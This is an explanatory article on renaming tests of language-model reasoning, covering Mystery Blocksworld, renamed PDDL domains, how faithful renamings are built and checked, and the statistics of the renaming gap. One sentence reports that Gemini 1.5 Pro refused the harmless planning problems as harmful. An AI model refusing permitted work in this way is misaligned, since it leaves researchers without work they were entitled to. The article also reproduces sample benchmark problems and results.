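# Renaming tests of reasoning: whether learned skill survives new names, objects and settings

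## What a renaming test asks

A renaming test compares how a solver handles two versions of a problem that have the same rules but are described in different words. Psychologists have given people such tests since the 1970s. Researchers in artificial intelligence now give them mainly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word across enormous collections of text. If a model does worse on the reworded version, or behaves differently, then the wording affected how it handled the problem. Researchers disagree about what this implies.

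### One problem in two stories

For example, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview a small problem with four blocks on a table. The blue block is on top of the orange one, and the red and yellow blocks stand alone. A single hand can move one block at a time, but not a block that has another on top of it. The goal is to have the orange block on top of the blue one. This takes four steps: unstack the blue block from the orange one, put it down on the table, pick up the orange block, and stack it on the blue one.

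The same researchers also set a stranger problem with four objects, a to d. At the start, b craves c and there is harmony; a, c and d are each a "planet", and a, b and d are each a "province". The goal is for c to crave b. The solver may attack, succumb, feast or overcome. The prompt (the text that the model receives) lists which facts each action requires and which it makes true or false.

These words don't help, but the rules are enough. Only overcoming makes one object crave another, and to overcome c from b, the solver needs "pain" on c and "province" on b. Attacking c would put pain on it, but only a province can be attacked, and c isn't one at the start. Feasting b from c makes c a province, but it also ends the harmony and puts pain on b. Succumbing b restores the harmony and removes the pain from b. So the plan is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, and overcome c from b.

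This is the same block problem with new names. Red is now a, blue is b, orange is c, and yellow is d. The other terms are renamed as follows.

| Blocks | Mystery words |
|---|---|
| pick up (from the table) | attack |
| put down | succumb |
| unstack | feast |
| stack | overcome |
| is clear (nothing on top) | province |
| is on the table | planet |
| the hand is empty | harmony |
| the hand is holding | pain |
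| is on top of | craves |

A problem's *surface features* are its names, objects, story and wording, which can change without changing its solution. Its *structure* consists of the possible states, the permitted actions, their effects and the goal. *Renaming*, or re-skinning, replaces the surface features consistently and keeps the structure the same. If the replacement also alters what an action requires or does, even by accident, it is a *rule change*, and comparing scores on the original and new versions no longer isolates the effect of the surface features.

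Two problems are *isomorphic* if their parts match one to one so that every solution of one translates into a solution of the other. Let *f* be this translation. For every state *s* and action *a*, *a* is allowed in *s* exactly when *f(a)* is allowed in *f(s)*, and the resulting states are also translations of each other. Applying this step by step shows that the plan *a₁, …, aₙ* reaches the goal if and only if *f(a₁), …, f(aₙ)* reaches the translated goal. The shortest plan therefore has the same length in both versions. Even so, problems of identical form can differ widely in difficulty for people, and *Thinking With a Mouse* likens isomorphic problems to optical illusions for this reason.

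*Transfer* is the effect of learning in one setting on performance or behaviour in another. For example, practising with blocks may or may not help someone who then meets the craving objects. Teachers care about transfer, and Greer and Harel (1998), in *The Role of Isomorphisms in Mathematical Cognition*, treat the ability to notice shared structure under different surface features as an inherent part of mathematical thinking.

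### Blocksworld, PDDL and the validator

The block problem belongs to Blocksworld, a standard exercise in automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. The rules fit in a paragraph, but the problems can be any size. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a widely used set of planning tests built around Blocksworld and a parcel-delivery domain. Its Blocksworld problems have three to five blocks and need at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps.

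Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL problem has two files. The domain file defines the kinds of fact and the available actions, and the task file lists the particular objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Here is the rule for putting down a block, first with the usual names and then with the Mystery words:

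```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (holding ?x)
  :effect (and (ontable ?x) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x))))

(:action succumb
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (pain ?x)
  :effect (and (planet ?x) (province ?x) (harmony)
               (not (pain ?x))))
```

Researchers score an answer with a validator, a program that executes the plan one step at a time. It checks that each action's preconditions hold before the action is carried out and that the goal is true at the end. Any plan that works passes, even if it includes unnecessary steps. In an example from Valmeekam and colleagues' *PlanBench*, GPT-4 needlessly lifts a red block off a blue one and takes six steps when four would be enough, but the plan still counts as a success.

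Changing the names makes no difference to a validator or to an ordinary planner, a program that searches for plans by applying the rules mechanically. Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) ran one such planner, Fast Downward, on 600 Blocksworld problems and on two renamed versions of the same set. It solved every problem in all three sets, in about a quarter of a second each.

The renamed domain is called Mystery Blocksworld. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models (2023)* traces the idea to a disguised planning domain by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, and distinguishes two disguises. A *deceptive version* uses misleading real words, such as "attack" for picking up a block. An *anonymised version* uses random or uninformative symbols. Other experiments use a *costumed version*, in which the new words form their own meaningful theme, as when a disease outbreak becomes a theft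 in a mansion.

### Why language models raise the question

A language model learns most of its abilities from text in which names and solutions appear together. People who write about picking things up and stacking them mostly describe the actions in a sensible order, and Blocksworld itself has been a textbook example for decades. A model that solves the block problem may therefore have applied the rules in the prompt, or it may have continued a familiar kind of text while making little use of them. Both routes end in the same four steps, so we can't tell from a score on the original version which one the model took. *PlanBench* includes renamed domains because words like "truck" and "pickup" connect a problem to what the model has absorbed about trucks and picking up, even though the prompt spells out every rule.

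*Contamination*, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in a model's training data, makes matters worse. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans? (2026)* counts exact copies as contamination, as well as paraphrases, translations and solution write-ups that preserve a problem's structure. *Measuring what Matters (2025)* adds memorised partial answers and closely related information. Renaming protects against some contamination, but a renamed test can also leak once its makers publish it. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues worried that Mystery Blocksworld might have leaked, since it had been public for a while, and generated a new version from random strings.

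Later stages of training may teach a model the rules of a domain, its vocabulary, or both. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model further on example problems with answers for it to imitate. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection (2024)* describes a benchmark with a training set of 4,000 problems per domain, which also includes two domains with renamed actions and objects. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts, and training reinforces those that earn a reward, such as a plan that a validator accepts. *Step-by-step reasoning*, or chain of thought, is the working that a model writes out before its answer. Reasoning models, of which o1-preview was among the first, learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought.

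### Success, method and habit

Most renaming tests measure the success rate, the share of problems solved. The *renaming gap* is the success rate on the original problems minus the success rate on the same problems with new names. In 2024 o1-preview solved 97.8% of Valmeekam and colleagues' plain Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of the versions in Mystery words and 37.3% of those in random strings, so the gaps were 45 and 60.5 percentage points. The larger gap is not purely an effect of names, because the random-string problems also used a different prompt format. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much later model, solved 245 of 360 tasks with ordinary names and 231 with random strings, a gap of about four points. The gap was reversed in one of the eight domains, Transport, where the model solved 34 tasks with random strings and 30 with ordinary names.

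A model's score can also stay the same after renaming while its method changes. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B the same Blocksworld problems under fifteen different sets of replacement names. When the names were random strings, the model identified the puzzle as Blocksworld in its written reasoning, translated the strings back into the usual terms, and finished in about 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers saw no such recognition under the other names, where successful solutions typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens as the model worked out what the actions did. They infer that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in the training data. So the random strings, which look like the most thorough disguise, were the weakest test of the model's grasp of unfamiliar rules. Accuracy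 also ranged from 0.05 to 0.47 depending on the names. It was lowest when the new words suggested reversible operations, such as opening and closing, or formed a coherent story, such as a gardening cycle.

Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, in its reasoning, also regularly identified four of their eight domains from structure alone. It lost only seven tasks in total across the four domains it never identified, so recognition cannot fully explain its success.

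A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to its method, though, because it can take a correct step and explain it wrongly. When o1-preview was given the four-block problem with random strings as names, its first action was correct, the equivalent of unstacking. But it said the action "reverses the relationship" between the two objects, when unstacking only takes one off the other.

Another question, besides success and method, is what a model tends to do when the rules leave it a choice. An *agent*, a model that acts over many turns, may have habits, which are regular preferences among the available actions. It may also pursue a goal, which is an outcome it acts to bring about across situations. A validator cannot detect habits or goals, because it passes any plan that works.

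Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three text games to look for habits. The agent plays a student investigating a disease outbreak on an island, a support engineer tracing an IT fault, or a detective investigating a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion. All three games have four stages and the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around. Across 1,890 sessions with three models, the disease story produced the most talking, the IT story the most reading and the mansion story the most testing. The researchers also assigned the agents personalities, such as "methodical and thorough". The story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the personality did. The games are not perfect isomorphs, since they differ slightly in how many characters and documents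 they contain, and this may explain a small part of the effect. But an agent could solve equally many cases in all three games while going about each one differently, and its success rate would not show the difference.

### Three views of the results

Some researchers think a drop under renaming shows that the model had memorised patterns. Valmeekam and colleagues interpreted the Mystery scores of models before o1 as evidence of "their essentially approximate retrieval nature", meaning that the models recalled similar text instead of reasoning. Others think many drops occur because the renaming removed information or the test was faulty. Consistent with this view, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* that valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0% when they replaced the predicate names in Blocksworld but left every optimal plan unchanged.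 Corrêa and colleagues are among those who think recent models depend much less on names than earlier ones did.

These views can each be right about different models, and restoring the information that the new names hide helps to separate them. If lost information is the only problem, restoring it should restore the score. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the full dictionary along with the Mystery problems, and it still solved only 10% of them, compared with about a third of the originals. This suggests that lost information alone does not explain GPT-4's lower score. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners (2026)* tested o4-mini, a later reasoning model, on a domain with names chosen to cause errors. When the researchers asked the model to translate the domain back into ordinary words, its success rate on one task rose from 0.60 to 0.98. Lost information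 seems to have been most of the problem for that model, though the names still lowered its score until it translated them.

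## How a renamed environment is built and checked

In planning problems, a renaming must meet an exact condition to leave the rules unchanged. This condition is harder to meet in environments that produce new text after every action, and a renaming can accidentally change other things even when the rules match.

### The matching condition

A state *s* is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Performing a legal action *a* produces a new state:

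*s′* = (*s* minus the facts that *a* deletes) plus the facts that *a* adds

A renaming is a map *f* that gives every symbol a new name. Facts and actions consist of symbols, so *f* also translates whole facts, actions and states. If *f* turns "is on" into "follows", c into "grain" and a into "coal", then it turns "c is on a" into "grain follows coal". The central requirement, already given, is that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′* exactly when *f(a)* leads from *f(s)* to *f(s′)*. In a full match, *f* is also one-to-one and three more conditions hold:
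- If the original starts in *s₀*, the renamed version starts in *f(s₀)*.
- State *s* satisfies the original goal exactly when *f(s)* satisfies the new one.
- Any reward for a step is the same in both versions.

If the agent sees only part of the state, what it sees must also correspond, and if actions have random outcomes, the probabilities must match.

Lequen, Cooper and Maris (2024), in *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models*, define the condition for planning problems without rewards. They compare it to recolouring a Rubik's cube consistently, so that every yellow facet becomes purple and so on. Their definition only requires *f* to correctly translate the start, the goal, and each action's preconditions and effects. Checking this is much less work than comparing states. Blocksworld has four action rules however many blocks there are, but three blocks and a hand already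 have 22 possible arrangements, and several hundred blocks have too many to list.

The check is this easy only for someone who has the map. Lequen and colleagues prove that finding a map between two problems is as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and lines are connected in the same way. So anyone who publishes a renamed environment should publish the map with it.

Under this condition, valid plans carry over step by step. The shortest plans also have the same length, because *f* is one-to-one. If the renamed version had a shorter plan, translating it back would give a plan shorter than the original's shortest, which is impossible. Matching sequences of actions also earn the same total reward, so the best strategy in one version translates into the best strategy in the other.

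The map has to be one-to-one, because giving two terms the same new name can change the rules. Suppose "free" replaces both "is clear" and "is on the table". A block on the table with another block on top of it then counts as free, so the hand may pick it up from underneath.

### One problem in four vocabularies

Block c is on block a, block b stands alone on the table, and the goal is to have a on b. The hand can hold only one block at a time, and it can't pick up a while c is on it. The shortest plan therefore has four steps: pick up c, put it on the table, pick up a, and stack a on b. C goes on the table because b must stay clear for a.

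A costumed version can be set in a rail yard with one small engine and plenty of sidings. Wagons stand in rows, one row to a siding, and the engine can take only the last wagon of a row. An anonymised version can use random strings as names. The two maps are below.

| Blocks | Rail yard | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| blocks a, b, c | coal, mail, grain | zu4, qe7, wn2 |
| is on top of | follows | hq5 |
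| is on the table | heads a siding | vd1 |
| is clear | ends its row | km8 |
| the hand is empty | the engine is idle | tf6 |
| the hand is holding | the engine has | bx3 |
| pick up | fetch | rj9 |
| put down | park | ly2 |
| unstack | uncouple | gs7 |
| stack | couple | pc4 |

With these maps, and the deceptive vocabulary of Mystery Blocksworld, the problem and its plan come out as follows.

| | Blocks | Rail yard | Random strings | Mystery words |
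|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | c is on a | grain follows coal | hq5 wn2 zu4 | c craves a |
| | a and b are on the table | coal and mail head sidings | vd1 zu4, vd1 qe7 | planet a, planet b |
| | b and c are clear | mail and grain end their rows | km8 qe7, km8 wn2 | province b, province c |
| | the hand is empty | the engine is idle | tf6 | harmony |
| Goal | a is on b | coal follows mail | hq5 zu4 qe7 | a craves b |
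| Step 1 | unstack c from a | uncouple grain from coal | gs7 wn2 zu4 | feast c from a |
| Step 2 | put down c | park grain | ly2 wn2 | succumb c |
| Step 3 | pick up a | fetch coal | rj9 zu4 | attack a |
| Step 4 | stack a on b | couple coal to mail | pc4 zu4 qe7 | overcome a from b |

The first step, unstacking c from a, requires that c is on a, c is clear and the hand is empty. It deletes those three facts and adds that the hand is holding c and a is clear. In the rail yard, uncoupling grain from coal requires that grain follows coal, grain ends its row and the engine is idle. It deletes those facts and adds that the engine has grain and coal ends its row. Feasting c from a deletes "c craves a", "province c" and "harmony", and adds "pain c" and "province a". The three results are exact translations of one another, and the same holds for the remaining steps.

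The example also shows that merging two names can shorten the solution. If "is clear" and "is on the table" both became "free", block a would be free at the start, so the hand could pick it up and stack it on b. The shortest plan would have two steps instead of four.

### Building the second version

The builder first lists the symbols to rename. In PDDL these are the names of the actions, the kinds of fact, the types of object and the objects themselves. Keywords such as "and" and "not" belong to the notation and stay the same. The builder must also replace the domain's name, including any mention of it in the instructions or worked examples. The prompt template in Corrêa and colleagues repeats this name in several sentences outside the PDDL files, including a checklist at the end. The template has a slot for the name, so the builder can insert a random one, but someone who renamed only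 the files would leave the word "blocksworld" in the prompt.

The next step is to choose how the old names map to new ones. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, renamed seven planning domains using new names that still made sense together. In one domain, the ferry became a squirrel that jumps between trees to move nuts. For their anonymised versions, they used numbered labels such as "action_1". Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024), in *ActionReasoningBench*, used random strings for the objects, properties and actions of 13 domains. Unlike a random string, a numbered label still shows that something is an action, though the layout of a PDDL file usually makes this clear anyway.

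A program then applies the map everywhere. It should replace only whole names, because replacing the letters "on" wherever they occur would also damage "ontable" and ":precondition". It should also make all the replacements at once. If the map swaps a and b, changing every a to b and then every b to a will turn both into a.

Rules in ordinary English need more work than rules in PDDL, because the sentences have to stay grammatical and keep the same meaning. Handa and colleagues translated their domain descriptions by hand and had two experts compare them with the PDDL. Three annotators also rated a sample of the questions for soundness and clarity, giving an average of 4.2 out of 5.

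Once the model has answered, the builder translates the plan back into the original names and runs the validator. Debnath and colleagues first check that every action in the answer uses a name from the renamed domain. They count an answer that uses an old name as a failure, even if the plan would otherwise work. This rule is reasonable, since the prompt asked for the new names, but a model that recognises the puzzle and replies with the old names has made a different mistake from one that can't solve it. It would be better to count such answers separately.

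The validator can also run directly on the renamed files, with the answer untranslated. The two verdicts should always agree, and a disagreement means a bug in the map or in the program that applies it. This check is worth running before any model is given the problems, using both plans from an ordinary planner and deliberately broken plans. If the renaming dropped a precondition, every correct plan would still pass, and only a plan that should fail would expose the error. Debnath and colleagues ran the half of such a test that uses correct plans, though for another purpose. They independently rebuilt the possible actions of seven domains, replayed 1,006 saved optimal plans and found no failures.

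### Environments that reply in text

A static problem shows the model all its text at the start, so a builder can read it through. An interactive environment generates text as the agent acts. It may describe the current location, offer a menu, report what an action did or explain why one failed, and the old theme can survive in any of these. For example, a rail yard might display "your hand is full" when the engine already has a wagon, which reveals the original theme. This message appears only after an illegal move, so someone who tested the yard with the correct four-step plan would never see it.

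*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) automates the production of themed environments and uses three layers of code to separate an environment's rules from its appearance. The lowest layer contains the rules and the true state, the middle layer selects the part of the state that the agent will see, and the top layer, called the skin, turns that selection into text or images. One set of rules can therefore have several skins.

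A language model first expands a theme into a detailed description and then into a structured specification. Coding agents (language models that write and run programs) use the specification to write the three layers, a generator of levels and a validator, fixing errors for up to 40 rounds. The researchers then discard environments that crash, can't produce valid levels, or consistently give GPT-4o-mini higher rewards than the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1, which suggests that the rewards are close to random. Of 100 themes, 65 survived, at an average cost of $4.12 per environment. Vague themes often caused problems. When a person reviewed the theme before coding began, 80% survived, compared with 60% of the rest.

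These checks show that an environment works, not that two skins match. In the published code, a new skin alone would not rename everything, because the action names and the messages reporting each action's result belong to the lowest layer. Each step also returns the raw observation alongside the themed one, so the program that runs the agent must pass on only the themed text.

A builder can compare two skins by running them side by side. The program picks an action in one, performs its translation in the other, and checks that the states, available actions, rewards and translated observations still agree. Many random runs that include illegal actions will reach text that a sensible player never triggers. Searching all the output for words from the old theme catches many of the remaining errors. It won't catch synonyms or phrases that hint at the old theme, so somebody still has to read a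 sample of the output.

Zhang and colleagues' published set also varies the wording without keeping the rules the same. It has 28 environments with sensible wording and eight with perverse wording, in which, for example, poison restores health. Seven models averaged 34.9% of the available reward on the sensible ones and 40.7% on the perverse ones. Perverse wording surely doesn't help, and the researchers suspected that the perverse environments were easier to begin with. So they took three sensible environments, kept the rules, inverted the display, and reported that performance dropped by 68.8%.

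This was a better comparison, but the inverted versions were not faithful renamings. In a grid world, the new display drew paths as "#" and walls as ".", while the legend still gave the old meanings. In a picture-completion game, the display showed 15 minus the true colour, but the actions for painting kept the true numbers, so an agent that wanted to match a neighbouring 15 had to paint 0. In terms of the matching condition, the researchers applied *f* to the observations but left the legend or the actions unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model they tested, had to work out that its instructions were false, so the drop in its score doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar names alone.

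### What can change by accident

Even when the rules match, the two versions can differ in other ways that affect a model, such as length. A common word like "stack" may be a single token where a random string takes several, so a plan of a thousand steps can become much longer. The model may also use more tokens to reason through the problem. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on renamed tasks, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. A failure at the limit is a real effect of the renaming, but it may mean only that the model ran out of tokens. Builders can choose names with similar token counts, set high output limits and report how many answers were cut short.

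New words can also be ambiguous where the old ones were not. In the rail yard, "coal follows mail" should mean that coal is directly behind mail, but a reader could take it to mean that coal is anywhere behind mail. Random strings have a milder version of this problem, since similar ones are easy to confuse.

A model's knowledge of a costume's theme can also affect its choices. In a railway costume, a model might try to move two wagons together, as real engines do, even though the rules forbid it. It might also avoid parking a wagon because real yards run out of sidings. A costume can help too, if its theme makes the right order of actions more obvious than the original did. Since a costume replaces one set of associations with another, it makes sense to try several themes before drawing a conclusion about costumes in general. Violent words such as "attack" might also lead a model to refuse.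 Debnath and colleagues counted refusals separately and found none, but their new names were meaningless.

Environments being compared should have the same numbers of objects, but story-based ones often don't. Wang and colleagues' three investigation games have between five and seven characters and between 12 and 15 documents. If a menu lists every character and document separately, an agent that picks at random will talk more in the game with more characters, whatever the story is about.

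Renaming can change the order of objects if a program sorts them alphabetically. Order can affect even ordinary computer programs. Stein and colleagues had language models write planning programs whose output could depend on the order of the objects and facts, so they ran each program on four random orderings and required all four to succeed. In a renaming test, the builder can keep the order the same by fixing it before applying the map.

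The instructions may also differ between versions. For the anonymised domains, Stein and colleagues slightly changed the prompt to stress that the model must copy every name exactly. This was reasonable, since models tend to paraphrase, but the original and costumed versions didn't get the same reminder. Including it in all three would have removed this difference.

### One renaming or a fresh one for each problem

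Mystery Blocksworld uses one fixed vocabulary for every problem. This makes scores comparable between models and over the years, and lets the builder refine the vocabulary by hand. But the vocabulary can end up in training data, and the result applies only to that vocabulary. If its words happen to be unusually confusing, testing a thousand more problems in the same words won't reveal it. This risk is considerable, because accuracy varied widely with the replacement names in the experiments of Kharlapenko and colleagues.

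Using a new vocabulary for each problem averages the results over many vocabularies and leaves no published list that could leak. But when the model fails a problem, it is unclear whether the problem or its vocabulary caused the failure. Random strings are easy to produce in large numbers, while coherent themed vocabularies are not. If an agent plays many levels in a row, changing the vocabulary each time also changes what the test measures, because the agent has to learn the words again at every level.

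A compromise is to write perhaps ten vocabularies and present every problem in each. The builder can then see how much of the variation comes from the problems and how much from the words. If this is too expensive, assigning the ten vocabularies to problems at random is better than relying on one.

### Measuring the gap and its uncertainty

Both versions should contain the same problems, because differences between problem sets can hide the effect of renaming. Debnath and colleagues tested the model Qwen 2.5-72B on separately generated sets of 40 problems. It solved 30% in Blocksworld and 35% in Mystery Blocksworld, the renamed version, so the strange names seemed to help. When the researchers renamed one set of 40 problems, the model's success rate fell by 27.5 percentage points.

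With paired problems, the thing to analyse is the difference on each problem. Let *dᵢ* be the score on problem *i* in its original version minus the score in its renamed version. It is 1 if the model solved only the original, −1 if it solved only the renamed version, and 0 if the two results agree. The renaming gap is the average of these differences, written *d̄*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for one model on two versions:

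standard error = √( Σ(*dᵢ* − *d̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) )

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimated gap, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of that estimate.

In an invented example, 40 problems come from eight templates, which are patterns such as "reverse a tower" or "swap two bottom blocks". Each template supplies five problems that differ only in details.

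| Template | Solved both | Only original | Only renamed | Neither | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 10 |

The model solved 31 originals (77.5%) and 21 renamed versions (52.5%), a gap of 25 points. If we treated the two scores as coming from different problems, the standard error would be 10.4 points. The paired formula gives 8.6 points because it removes the variation from some problems being hard in both versions. The 95% interval runs from about 8 to 42 points, which looks like good evidence of a real gap.

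But the 40 problems are not 40 independent pieces of evidence. Nearly all of the losses come from templates 2, 5 and 7. Presumably the new names obscure some step that those templates need, and once the model has failed on one such problem, failing on its four siblings tells us little more. The right formula first adds up the deviations within each template and only then squares them:

clustered standard error = (1/*n*) √( Σ over templates of (sum of *dᵢ* − *d̄* within the template)² )

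This comes to 13.6 points, and the interval now runs from about −2 to 52, so the same results no longer rule out a gap of zero. Even this interval is somewhat too narrow, because eight templates are too few for the formula to be reliable.

Miller reports that clustered standard errors were about three times as large as naive ones, which treat every question as independent, on a reading test with many questions per passage. They were nearly twice as large on a mathematics test that repeats each question in ten languages. The mathematics test closely resembles a renaming experiment, with languages in place of vocabularies. A set of 250 problems in ten vocabularies has 2,500 items but only 250 independent problems, or fewer if the problems share templates.

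Another way to make the correction is to draw whole clusters at random many times and measure how much the result varies, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. One can also fit a mixed-effects model, a regression in which each cluster has its own offset. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that, unlike Miller's formula, such a model assumes the same degree of similarity within every cluster.

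Many papers publish only totals, which are not enough to calculate a paired standard error. For example, Corrêa and colleagues found a gap of about four points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The totals for each domain imply that at least 22 of the 360 tasks were solved in one version but not the other. If exactly 22 were, the confidence interval for the gap is roughly 1.4 to 6.4 points, before any correction for clustering. If more than about 50 were, the interval includes zero. Publishing the result for every problem in both versions would let readers calculate the standard error.

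A model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so some results would change even without renaming. Running the original version twice shows how often this happens. Averaging several attempts per problem reduces this noise. In an example by Miller with evenly spread difficulty, making four attempts instead of one halves the variance of a score. However, the extra attempts must not be counted as extra problems.

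Detecting a small gap takes many problems. If the differences vary as much as in the table, a test needs about 37 independent problems for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 25 points, and about 925 for a gap of five. If problems from the same template are also as similar as in the table, the five-point gap requires roughly 2,300.

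## The view that failure under renaming reveals memorised patterns

### The argument

A solver that works only from the stated rules does not rely on the names in them, so its scores on the original and renamed versions should differ only by chance. A large drop after renaming therefore means that the solver was using the names. On this view, it was using them to retrieve solutions to similar problems from its training.

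Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads a planning research group at Arizona State University, is the view's most prominent advocate. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes what language models are good at as "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model has no such records and rebuilds a likely continuation of the prompt word by word. Its answer may be new text and still be right only because similar texts were right. So the view doesn't require an exact copy of the test problem in the training data.

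Kambhampati accepts that models often give correct answers, but thinks a correct answer is weaker evidence of reasoning in a model than in a person. A job candidate could pass an interview by memorising the answer to every interview question. Few people have the time, since they have "a life on the side", but a model trained on the whole web doesn't have this limitation. A model may also have learned shortcuts that usually work. Kambhampati counts using a shortcut as reasoning only if you can "establish from first principles that your hunch is actually correct".

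When GPT-4 did somewhat better at planning than earlier models, his group wanted to know whether it was planning or just retrieving from a larger body of text. They could test this by renaming, which makes retrieval less effective but leaves the planning problem unchanged.

### Planning problems in 2023 and 2024

The group published two papers called *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* in 2023. The first, published in February, reported that GPT-3, InstructGPT-3 and BLOOM solved fewer Blocksworld problems when the names in them were disguised, and concluded that models "might not be reasoning at an abstract level".

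GPT-4's results became the standard evidence for the view. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 206 of 600 problems with ordinary names (34.3%), 26 with the deceptive Mystery words (4.3%) and 12 with random strings (2%). Without the example, it solved 210, 1 and 0. It still did poorly when the rules were written in PDDL instead of English, solving 106 ordinary problems and 3 deceptive ones. The second paper, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, concluded that the models' planning successes probably came from matching patterns, since real reasoning would survive a change of names.

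The worked example may have helped GPT-4 with the Mystery words by giving it something to copy. In one of the published prompts, the example and the new problem need the same four actions in the same order. A model could solve the new problem by repeating those actions with the objects from the new start and goal, with little idea of what the actions do.

Valmeekam and colleagues also found that GPT-4 wasn't consistently better at ordinary Blocksworld problems when the solutions were shorter. This would be surprising if GPT-4 searched through possible moves, since a shorter plan leaves fewer chances to go wrong, but less so if it simply predicts the next word whatever the problem requires.

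*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* describes a more direct sign of retrieval. When the researchers gave a model Blocksworld in Mystery words, it tended to answer with the original Blocksworld actions instead of the renamed ones. The original actions appeared nowhere in the renamed rules, so the model must have got them from its training. However, the renamed prompt kept much of the original's sentence structure, as in "I can only attack or feast one object at a time", so the model may have recognised the sentences instead of the rules.

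The 2024 results are now dated, but they show how the argument developed. Valmeekam and colleagues gave the same problems to newer models, including o1-preview and o1-mini, which had come out about a week earlier. The table shows how many of the 600 problems some of the models solved, with GPT-4 for comparison.

| Model | Worked example | Ordinary names | Mystery words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
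| GPT-4 | yes | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | no | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 346 | 19 | not reported |
| Claude 3 Opus | no | 356 | 0 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 376 | 5 | not reported |
| o1-mini | no | 340 | 115 | not reported |
| o1-preview | no | 587 | 317 | 224 |

The counts are safer to use than the published percentages. The 2023 table gives InstructGPT-3's 14 deceptive problems out of 600 as 0.23% instead of 2.3%. The 2024 paper gives GPT-4's 210 as 34.6% instead of 35.0%, and the 247 Mystery problems that o1-preview solved with a worked example as 41.6% instead of 41.2%.

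GPT-4 scored 35% on the ordinary problems and Llama 3.1 405B scored 63%, but both scored below 1% on the Mystery problems. If the newer models had become better at planning in general, their scores should have risen at least somewhat on both versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery score because it refused the problems as harmful.

The o1 models did not follow this pattern. Even o1-mini, which did worse than Llama 3.1 405B on ordinary names, solved 23 times as many Mystery problems. o1-preview solved 224 problems that used the new random strings, which it can't have seen before. It also took about twice as long on the Mystery problems as on the ordinary ones, 83 seconds compared with 40.

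Kambhampati's group therefore changed their description. They called earlier models "approximate retrievers" but wrote that o1 seemed "to have been trained to be an approximate reasoner". They guessed that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach it which reasoning steps to write, much as AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, learned which moves to make.

They still found o1-preview's reasoning unreliable. It solved only 26 of 110 larger problems that used ordinary names and needed at least 20 steps. They also made 100 problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal. The model recognised that 27% of these were impossible with ordinary names and 16% with random strings, and usually gave a full plan for the rest. With random strings, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, which it never did with ordinary names. The failures on long problems are harder to interpret,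 because this early version seemed to have a cap on its reasoning tokens and may have run out.

### Familiar sums with different numbers

The same argument has been influential in school mathematics, although most of the evidence there comes from changing numbers. GSM8K is a popular collection of word problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates. Each template had slots for names and numbers, along with conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer to a question about sharing things out. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models.

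Each model saw eight worked examples and wrote out its reasoning. Most used greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next token, so a model would normally give the same answer if asked a question twice. Even so, scores varied considerably from set to set, with a gap between the best and worst sets of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range, as contamination would produce.

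When the researchers replaced only names, such as those of people, foods and currencies, the original score was close to the middle of the new scores. Scores fell further and varied more when they replaced only numbers, and more still when they replaced both.

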